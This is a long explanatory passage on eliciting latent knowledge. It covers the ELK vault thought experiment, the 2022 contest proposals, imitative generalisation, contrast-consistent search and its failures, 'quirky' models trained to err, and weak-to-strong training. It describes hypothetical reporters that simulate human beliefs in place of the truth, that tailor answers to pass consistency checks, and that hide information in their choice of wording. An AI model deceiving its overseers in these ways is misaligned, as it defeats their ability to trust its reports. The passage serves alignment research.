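Another remedy is to compare the reporter's answers across many cases. Two plans might both involve tampering, with nearly the same actions and nearly the same video, but the tampering leaves a visible trace in only one of the videos. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that case, it may be a human simulator.

The report gives a numerical example of a subtler sign. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, and the vault has a 1% chance of doing so. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor assigns these plans a 49% chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond appears safe. People can see the memory accesses but don't understand their effect, and put the chance of tampering at 1%.

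The diamond will therefore appear safe in about half of these cases, nearly always because of tampering. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a safe diamond in 1%, and treats the two as independent. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. If the diamond appears safe, a person would think it about equally likely that the vault worked or that someone tampered with the camera. Over all the cases, the simulator reports a 25% chance of each, but well under a 1% chance of both. If the two were independent, both would happen in about 6% of cases. People can notice that one event seems to rule out the other, which is odd, and penalise this pattern without knowing what happened in any single case.

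A reporter that starts with the simulated person's beliefs can pass this test too. It looks for combinations of events that would produce a suspicious pattern and adjusts its answers in the opposite direction. It has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, but it doesn't need the full predictor for that. If the labeller's net has *N* variables and the predictor's has 10¹² × *N*, an intermediate model with 2*N* might reveal enough of the errors with a tiny fraction of the computation that translation requires.

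Many simpler checks would not catch even an unadjusted human simulator. Suppose a person watches the video after an undetectable theft and concludes that the robber gave up, the camera works and the diamond is on the pedestal. A reporter that simulates this person will say that the diamond is there, deny that it is missing, give the same answers if someone rewords the questions, and predict that the diamond will still be there in a minute. All its answers come from one coherent picture of the world, so they agree with one another. They also agree with what the person checking them expects, because the picture is that person's own. (The next section covers probes trained on the rule about negation, and tests on models fine-tuned to err.)

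Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false but consistent set of answers will always exist. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas people usually also rely on assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. Consistency checks might still help if false answers take more computation to keep consistent than true ones. They compare this to questioning two witnesses who cannot communicate. A single liar can look for the most convincing story, but two liars need stories that agree whatever each is asked. Similarly, if the checks compare randomly chosen cases, a false answer in one case has to fit the answers in a huge number of others. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

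At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. If the direct translator answers that the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes and after 11 minutes, those answers might agree because the predictor has a variable for each time and a strong connection between the two. The human simulator's answers would agree because it searches for a story in which they do. The researchers had no definition of a "reason" that a training program could use. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

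### Agreement and usefulness: proposals from the 2022 contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas. Its rules, published in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, required an entry to handle every counterexample described so far. *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each. A proposal could win without solving the problem if defeating it took a new counterexample.

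Some entrants proposed training many reporters, on different data or from different random starting points, and selecting those that agree with the rest. This can work only if some of them are direct translators. If training favours human simulators, most of the reporters will simulate the same kind of person and agree that the diamond is safe. Selecting for agreement will then favour the simulators further.

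For someone who had to deploy a powerful system with little preparation, Christiano and colleagues recommend using several reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. A single direct translator could then block a plan, however many human simulators reported no tampering. This stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

Another proposal, by Sam Marks, requires the reporter to give similar answers in similar situations. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames of the security video, so the camera doesn't record it going up. Between the ninth and tenth attempts, the direct translator's answers hardly change, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Penalising such jumps requires a way to tell which situations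 are similar, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. But if the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state while greatly changing the situation it describes, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

The most common way to reward usefulness was to give the reporter's answers to a second AI system that uses them in a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers about hidden events should help that system more than answers that repeat a person's mistaken beliefs. The Alignment Research Center replied that the answers could help by serving as a code. "The diamond is safe" and "the diamond remains safe" mean the same to a person, but the choice between them can give the second system one bit of information.

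Restricting the reporter to yes or no prevents this, and consistency checks limit how freely it can answer questions that people are unsure about. But the video always leaves some facts open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A reporter could encode information in its choice among the many possible worlds that fit the video. Removing irrelevant questions would not be enough, because the video also leaves relevant facts open, such as whether someone tampered with the camera. The organisation gave prizes to proposals that only this second kind of code could defeat, because it was unsure whether such a code would be practical to compute.

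A related proposal has the predictor pass part of its work to a system that reasons as a person would, with the reporter translating between them. An honest description of the vault would let that system do useful work. But the reporter could also describe an imaginary room where a computer runs whatever calculation the predictor needs, and where what happens next depends on the computer's output. The system would then carry out the calculation, even though the description had nothing to do with the vault.

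Rewarding answers that help people predict the video fails because the human simulator already has the whole predicted video and can give whatever answers would lead a person to expect it. For example, a person who believes that the diamond is safe and the camera works will correctly predict a picture of a diamond, even if both beliefs are false.

### Imitative generalisation

Another proposal is to give people the predictor's knowledge so that they can judge the hard cases themselves. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a set *D* of cases with known outcomes, such as forecasts from past years, and a set *D*\* of new cases. How a network trained on *D* generalises to *D*\* depends on details of its training, and its predictions may differ greatly from what a person would conclude from the same data. But *D* may be too large for any person to study.

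Imitative generalisation, the later name for this idea, searches for a body of background knowledge *z* that would let people do without studying *D*. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, presents it as a way for overseers to gain access to everything a model knows. The search looks for the *z* that maximises

log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over the cases *x* in *D* and their known outcomes *y*. Both probabilities are human judgements. P(*z*) is how plausible people find the background knowledge, and P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability they would give to the outcome if they accepted it. In practice, networks would learn to predict these judgements, because no one could make them for every candidate *z*.

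Suppose the labelled data include 100 photographs of huskies, all taken on snow, and the people doing the task have never heard of huskies. One candidate *z* describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. Another defines a husky as any picture with a white lower half. With either description, people would give the label "husky" a probability of 95% for each photograph, so the log probabilities sum to 100 × ln 0.95, or about −5.1. If people give the first description a 1 in 100 chance of being right and the second 1 in a million, ln P(*z*) is −4.6 and −13.8 respectively. The totals are −9.7 and −18.9, so the search selects the first description. People who use it will recognise a husky on grass, which a network that had learned to detect snow would miss.

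Human plausibility judgements can break a tie like this, but they offer little protection against biased labels. For the 1,000 marked answers, "the label indicates whether the answer is correct" scores about 325 units worse on the data than "the label indicates whether the answer is correct or confident". People would have to find the second description about e³²⁵ times less plausible to offset this. The labels in *D* therefore need to be nearly free of systematic error. The vault example meets this condition because *D* consists of what the camera recorded, which no person had to judge.

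Once the search has found the best *z*, people use it to judge a random sample of the new cases, and a network learns to imitate those judgements on the rest. The network then handles only cases like those it trained on, and generalising from old cases to new ones depends on human reasoning. In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo points out that rare failures could still get through. Suppose people check *N* answers and the network then gives 10*N* more, with a 1 in 10*N* chance of a catastrophic answer each time. The network has about a 90% chance of passing every check and about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe afterwards. Christiano agrees that the method ensures good answers only on average, and that something else has to handle rare failures.

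The method requires people to judge how plausible *z* is as a whole and work out what it implies in each case, probably with AI assistants, because *z* could be enormous. Christiano expects it to be about as large as the network's own parameters and, if it is to be as useful as an ordinary network, to look much like them. A text of that length would be hard to use. Another option is a network with notes on what its parts do, but then people have to check the notes. A wrong note, such as one that called the snow detector a husky detector, would not make the predictions on the 100 photographs any worse.

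Christiano and colleagues also raise an objection that would remain even if the search worked perfectly. They want *z* to add facts about the camera's electronics to what people already believe about diamonds and robbers. But the *z* that best predicts the video may describe the world in other terms and have no variable for a diamond. People could then use it to predict every frame and still not know whether the diamond is on the pedestal. They could examine how *z* makes its predictions, and the right translation might be obvious once someone found it. They would still need a way to tell the right translation from one that only matches what they would believe after watching the video.

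## Contrast-consistent search: a probe trained on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tested a consistency check on real language models, a year after Christiano and colleagues published their analysis of such checks. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for the truth in a model's internal activations. It trains without labels, so it cannot learn a labeller's bias from them, and relies instead on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

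### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes new activations from those of the layer before. A probe is a small classifier that takes one layer's activations as input and outputs, for example, the probability that the text is true. Most of the probes in this section are linear: they multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. Training changes the probe's weights but not the language model's.

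Probes usually learn from labelled examples, but CCS uses contrast pairs. A contrast pair is one question with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version must be true and the other false, and a program can write both without needing a label for either.

The two versions also differ in their last word, and a probe that detected only "yes" and "no" would never classify both versions as true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations by subtracting the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and they do the same for "no". Suppose one activation averages 7 over the "yes" versions and 3 over the "no" versions, and its values for the question about cats are 8 and 2. The normalised values are 1 and −1. The subtraction removes the average difference between "yes" and "no" and leaves only how far this question's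 values are from those averages.

### The two terms of the loss

Let x⁺ be the "yes" version of a question, x⁻ the "no" version, and p the probability that the probe gives to a version being true. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. It rules out rating both versions true or both false, but a probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 every time. The second term, for confidence, rules that out because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. On its own, the confidence term would allow a probe to give zero to everything.

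| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 for the first row and 0.15 for the last. These answers are opposite but have the same loss. A probe that gives high values to true statements therefore does no better in training than one that gives high values to false ones, so training sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is "yes".

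Burns and colleagues labelled the two groups "true" and "false" in whichever way gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. This requires some known answers, but only enough to choose between two options. They add that conjunctions could in principle identify the false group without labels. Joining one statement from each group with "and" must produce a false statement, so the group that the conjunction falls into is the false one.

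### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten sets of two-option questions, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of texts, whether one sentence implies another, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model the question without worked examples and takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. A calibrated version of zero-shot prompting shifts the threshold so that half the answers fall on each side, which helps because the datasets were balanced.

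Zero-shot prompting was right 62.8% of the time on average, calibrated prompting 67.2% and CCS 71.2%. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model, T0, which had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. The gain from CCS over calibrated prompting ranged from nearly 13 points for T5 to a loss of two points for RoBERTa. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

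The researchers also tried to make the models' own answers worse by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seems to be the case that matters, where the output is wrong but the activations still contain the right answer. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the extra text may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to imitate mistakes.

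Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method with neither a consistency term nor a confidence term. It takes the difference between the normalised activations of the two versions, finds the direction in which these differences vary most (their first principal component), and sorts the questions by which side of zero they fall on along that direction. This method reached 70.1%, only about a point below CCS. They concluded that truth is a salient feature. The result also suggests that most of the success came from the contrast pairs and not from the rule about negation, in which case the method could find a more salient feature instead of truth.

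### Any feature that flips can reach the minimum

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, took up this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* and proved that the loss does not distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature.

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for instance 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Consider a probe with p(x⁺) = *h* and p(x⁻) = 1 − *h*, so that its output flips between the two versions. The terms of the loss are

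- consistency: (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0
- confidence: min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero.

Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. This probe's loss is zero, and its averaged answer to every question is *h*. Its loss is therefore as low as that of a probe that answers every question correctly, even though its answers come from counting letters.

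A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If one replaces p with 1 − p in both versions of any chosen questions, the loss stays the same, provided that the confidence term treats probabilities near one the same as those near zero, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues make. So if a probe tracks correctness on the 1,000 labelled answers, flipping its outputs on the 100 confident wrong answers would produce a probe that imitates the labeller and has exactly the same loss.

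The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can compute them from a real model's activations or that training would find them. Burns and colleagues had claimed only that few other features in a language model were likely to satisfy the rule, so their claim had to be tested on real models.

### An inserted word and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The methods that use no labels classified the reviews well before the words were added, but their accuracy then fell to 50%, which is chance. The principal-component method and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts by the inserted word instead, and some of those probes did so with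 100% accuracy. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the activations contained information about the reviews' sentiment.

No real dataset is likely to contain such a feature, so the next experiment used the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice. The prompt gave her view of each review, and the researchers chose that view at random. The probes trained without labels mostly predicted Alice's view rather than the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether the word Alice used matches the word at the end of the prompt, without representing her beliefs.

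Their third experiment is the closest to learning from a biased labeller. Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text. It was told that Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. The prompt included examples of these wrong answers and of her correct answers on other topics, but not her answer to the new question. Although CCS uses no labels, almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and mostly right answers about everything else. But the principal-component method stayed accurate, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL, so the effect depends on the method and the model.

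Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more rules would remove crude distractions such as "Banana" but not the beliefs of a simulated person, because those beliefs, like the human simulator's answers, are consistent with one another. Burns had suggested that a model might contain so few features with this consistency that people could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

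### Removing distractions by cluster

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how a feature involving "Banana" could flip between the two versions of a question even though the word appears in both. They suppose that a model also represents combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". For example, such a combination might make the "positive" version exceed the "negative" version by 6 along some direction when the prompt ends in "Banana", but by only 2 when it ends in "Shed". Ordinary normalisation subtracts the overall average difference, 4, which leaves +2 for "Banana" and −2 for "Shed". A probe can then reach a low loss by sorting the prompts by word.

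Laurito and colleagues' remedy, cluster normalisation, first averages the activations of the two versions of each question and groups questions whose averages are similar. It then normalises each group separately. If the groups match the inserted words, the program subtracts 6 from the "Banana" differences and 2 from the "Shed" differences, and both become zero. This should not remove the difference between true and false, because every pair contains one true and one false version, so averaging should cancel that difference before the questions are grouped. The researchers say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

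They tested the method mainly on the model Mistral-7B, again with film reviews.

| Distraction and method | Accuracy with ordinary normalisation | Accuracy with cluster normalisation | Probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words, principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion, CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion, principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

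Laurito and colleagues found the original problem milder than Farquhar's group had. On Mistral-7B, most of the CCS probes were no better than chance on the reviews, but few predicted Alice's stated opinion. On the topic dataset, they could not reproduce the earlier failure with any of three models.

Cluster normalisation does not help if the prompt changes whose knowledge the model simulates. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% with a prompt that introduced the answers as those of a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65% and 76%. There is also a reason to doubt that it could remove the beliefs of a labeller. Whether the labeller would accept an answer flips between the two versions of a question, just as truth does, so averaging the versions would cancel it and the grouping could not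 detect it. (A later section covers *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which finds that salient features other than truth harm a range of probing and prompting methods.)

### Models trained to make systematic errors

The experiments so far altered prompts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues instead trained models to give wrong answers and then looked for the right ones in the activations. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and had a systematic error when it contained "Bob".

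Bob's errors follow simple rules. When he checks addition, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he marks 34 + 25 = 69 as true and 34 + 25 = 59 as false. He thinks the most populous city in a region is its capital, and he considers a product review positive if it includes any of 2,000 positive words. The model imitates Bob's biased labels when his name is in the prompt, but it can answer correctly when the name is Alice, at least on the tasks it learned well. The experiment therefore tests whether the model's activations also contain the right answer when it gives Bob's.

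The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one. If a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2, it scores the true statement higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

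Mallen and colleagues then calculate how much of the gap between wrong and right answers a probe recovers. Their version of performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor and ceiling are both AUROCs measured against the truth. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 would recover half the gap. The hard questions are the hardest quarter of a dataset and the easy questions are the easiest quarter, by measures such as the size of the numbers to be added.

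| Probe | Trained on Alice's prompts, tested on Bob's | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | Trained on all questions without labels, tested on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples, contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | – |
| Labelled examples, single prompts | 81% | 68% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Principal component | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The probes in the table that were trained with labels use logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier. The best of them was trained on correct labels for easy questions, and it recovered three-quarters of the gap on questions harder than any in its training set, in prompts where the model's output was systematically wrong.

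CCS did worse when trained on all the data, although its designers intended it to be trained this way. The mixed data contain both names, which may have distracted the probe as "Banana" and "Shed" did, but Mallen and colleagues did not test this. CCS also did worse when the questions came in many wordings. On Mistral-7B, switching from one template to a mixture of at least ten lowered its PGR from 67% to about zero, while the PGR of the best probe trained with labels fell from 87% to 83%.

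The probes with labels needed a careful choice of layer. In the middle layers they usually kept reporting the truth when the name changed to Bob, but in later layers some of them followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on its own kind of prompt as at any other layer. This choice requires no labels for Bob's prompts. CCS rarely followed the output in any layer, and its performance on Alice's prompts was a good guide to its performance on Bob's. They suggest looking for a method that combines this reliability with the higher accuracy of training on labels. (The section on automated search describes a larger method that includes a probe.)

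If a probe cannot recover the right answer, it may still help to know that the output is unreliable. The same study recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for a new question differed from that pattern. With the best probes, this measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour.

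These results depend on training the probes with correct labels. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and tested them on Alice's prompts, the probes did not switch to the correct answers as the model's output did. A probe can give the correct answer when the model's output is biased, but training it on biased labels can still make it wrong.

The quirky models also needed to represent the truth to answer whenever the name was Alice. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always use a process that departs from the truth only on questions that people cannot check, as the human simulator in the vault example would. They did not test such a model. Their training method may also have helped the probes. In most experiments they changed the weights only slightly, and when they retrained all the weights for comparison, the best probe's PGR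 on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%.

### Negation, "and" and "or"

A probe that works on simple statements may have learned something other than truth. If it has learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together, it will give high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on statements often failed on their negations. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked whether the probes or the models caused these failures.

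They trained four kinds of probe on correctly labelled statements about six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on the statements' negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B's chat version upwards, the kind of probe made hardly any difference, which suggests that the failures came from how the weaker models represent truth.

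Success here meant only an AUROC above 0.5, so a successful probe did better than chance but was not necessarily reliable. The comparison also covers only two generations of one model family, with no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also did better than chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though "or" was harder for three of the topics. The probes also generalised to answers to questions. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe classified about four in five answers as true, and 64.1% of those were right. This implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were right, so the probe detected many errors but still accepted most of the wrong answers.

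All these probes learned from statements on which common belief and fact agree. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably detect the overlap between what people widely accept and what is true. A representation of common belief would also reverse under negation and combine correctly with "and" and "or", so passing these tests does not establish whether a probe has found common belief or truth. Telling them apart would require statements that the model represents correctly and most people get wrong.

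## Weak-to-strong training: whether a capable student copies a weaker teacher's errors

Probes read a model's activations without changing the model. Developers more often train the model itself on whatever labels they have, even if the labeller is less capable than the model. To find out what a model learns from such labels, researchers can use a task with known answers and withhold them during training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI, with small language models standing in for human labellers. (Collin Burns also led the earlier work on CCS.)

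### Teacher, student and ceiling

The researchers first fine-tune a small pretrained model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task. The teacher then labels new examples, some of them incorrectly. The researchers fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, and fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. This copy's score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done with a perfect labeller.

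Performance gap recovered (PGR), which the last section used for probes, here expresses the student's score as a share of the distance between the other two:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy. In a side experiment on classifying photographs, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a PGR of about 42%. A less capable student with the same teacher scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. It classified fewer photographs correctly than the first student but recovered more of the gap between the teacher and its own ceiling, so a higher PGR does not always mean a better model.

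The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The pretraining compute of the largest was about ten million times that of the smallest. There were three families of tasks:

- Language tasks: 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of reviews, all converted to yes-or-no questions.
- Chess puzzles: predicting the best move in a given position.
- Reward modelling: predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, with comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

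Students did better than their teachers in almost every setting, but how much better depended heavily on the task.

| Task family | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Most successful change | PGR after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | About 25% with the smallest teacher and the largest student; often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | Nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student |
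| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when the student was only slightly larger | Bootstrapping | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations | 10 to 20 points higher |

These scores date from December 2023 and describe one family of models, which newer ones have long since overtaken. (A later section covers the methods that AI agents found for the same problem in 2026.)

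Bootstrapping replaces the one large step from teacher to student with several small ones. The teacher labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels new data for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. This helped in chess, where plain fine-tuning worked well when the gap between teacher and student was small and badly when it was large. In language tasks and reward modelling, a larger gap did not lower the PGR in this way, and bootstrapping brought small gains in language tasks and none in reward modelling.

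The chess results also show why a positive PGR may not be impressive. Some large students with very weak teachers solved more puzzles than their teachers but fewer than the same models did without any fine-tuning.

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without the labels showing which replies people preferred. They hoped this would make reply quality a more salient feature. The ceiling model received the same extra training, so the higher PGR does not come merely from a better-prepared student. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, and the student may have learned something about good replies from them.

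Many other changes did not help. One was a consistency requirement, in which the student reworded each question and training penalised it for answering the two versions differently. This did not improve results on the language datasets that the researchers tried. Training only on the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80% were. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so these results are only weak evidence against them.

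### How the confidence loss lets the student disagree

The auxiliary confidence loss adds a second term to the training penalty, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer even when the teacher's label differs:

L = (1 − α) × CE(*f*, *w*) + α × CE(*f*, *ŝ*).

Here *f* is the probability that the student gives to "yes", *w* is the teacher's probability, and *ŝ* is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. CE(*f*, *t*) is the cross-entropy, the usual training penalty for predicting *f* when the target is *t*. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy term with the target (1 − α)*w* + α*ŝ*.

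Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the student gives it 0.3, and α is 0.75. The student's answer rounds to 0, so the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2. Plain fine-tuning would have pulled the student up from 0.3 towards 0.8, but this loss pulls it down towards 0.2. If the student had started at 0.6, its answer would have rounded to 1, and the target would have been 0.95.

A student trained only on its own answers might drift away from the task, and two details of the method help to prevent this. First, α starts at zero, so that the student learns the task from the teacher, and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Second, the rounding threshold moves so that exactly half of the answers in each batch round to 1, which stops the student from becoming confident that every answer is "yes". This works because about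 half of the correct answers in each dataset are "yes". Like Jiang and Nachum's method, the threshold adjustment uses a known fact about the correct labels as a whole, but it made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models.

The loss rewards confidence whether or not the student is right. If the student has already learned one of the teacher's errors by the time α rises, the second term strengthens the error. The method therefore assumes that the student's own predictions are better than the teacher's and remain so through the first part of training. Both assumptions seem to have held for large students on the language tasks, and for many datasets the student recovered nearly the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it.

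### A replication with open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) as the teacher and Llama 3 8B (8 billion) as the student. It measured performance by AUROC instead of accuracy. On four of its 25 datasets, teacher, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, so there was no gap between teacher and ceiling to recover. The student beat its teacher on all the other 21.

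The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models, but the improvements were harder to reproduce. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A *t*-test on the size of the differences gave *p* = 0.135 and a rank-based test gave *p* = 0.079, so chance could plausibly explain the advantage. This is consistent with the large gains at OpenAI, because the loss had little effect there on models of about this size. If training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, as EleutherAI roughly assumes, its student used about 256 times as much compute as its teacher. That gap is small by the standards of the original study.

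EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels. If the first student is better than the teacher, the copy learns from better labels, and even if it imitated them perfectly, it would be no worse than the first student. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also trained probes on the student's activations with the teacher's labels, and used the probes to answer the questions directly, to replace the labels, or to identify the most doubtful 10% of labels for removal. None of these methods brought consistent improvement either.

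The group suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would explain why none of the other changes helped, though they might also have failed for separate reasons. The group warns that the negative results may not hold for larger models.

### Evidence that students copy errors

With unlimited data, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels should learn to imitate the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues looked for signs of this in training runs of ordinary length. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student was apparently learning the kinds of mistake that the teacher makes; it could not have been memorising individual labels, because it had seen no example twice.

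On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have given a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out questions doesn't require them, but it gave a PGR 10 points lower than stopping at the true peak. On reward modelling, stopping at the true peak raised the PGR by about five points, and adding the extra training on conversations brought it to between 30% and 40%.

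The researchers also counted how often student and teacher gave the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its teacher only where the teacher is right, so it would agree with a 70% accurate teacher 70% of the time. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the two must have shared some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on the questions the teacher got wrong. In a few settings, the student matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it was trained on.

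Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever it is trained on. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit smaller models' errors, at least with limited fine-tuning data. If so, the good results on language tasks depend partly on the kind of errors small models make, and another labeller's errors might be easier to learn.

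To test this, they built teachers whose errors were easy or hard to predict. The teachers were linear probes trained on a medium-sized model's activations on a set of science questions, and each could read only some of the numbers in the activations. The students were probes that could read all of them. A student could copy its teacher exactly by giving the extra numbers a weight of zero, and the students improved little on their teachers.

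The researchers then replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of mistakes on randomly chosen questions. No feature predicted these errors, and the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a limited probe. The student was roughly as accurate as the probe's original labels. It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, which is what we would expect from the arithmetic of the 1,000 labelled answers.

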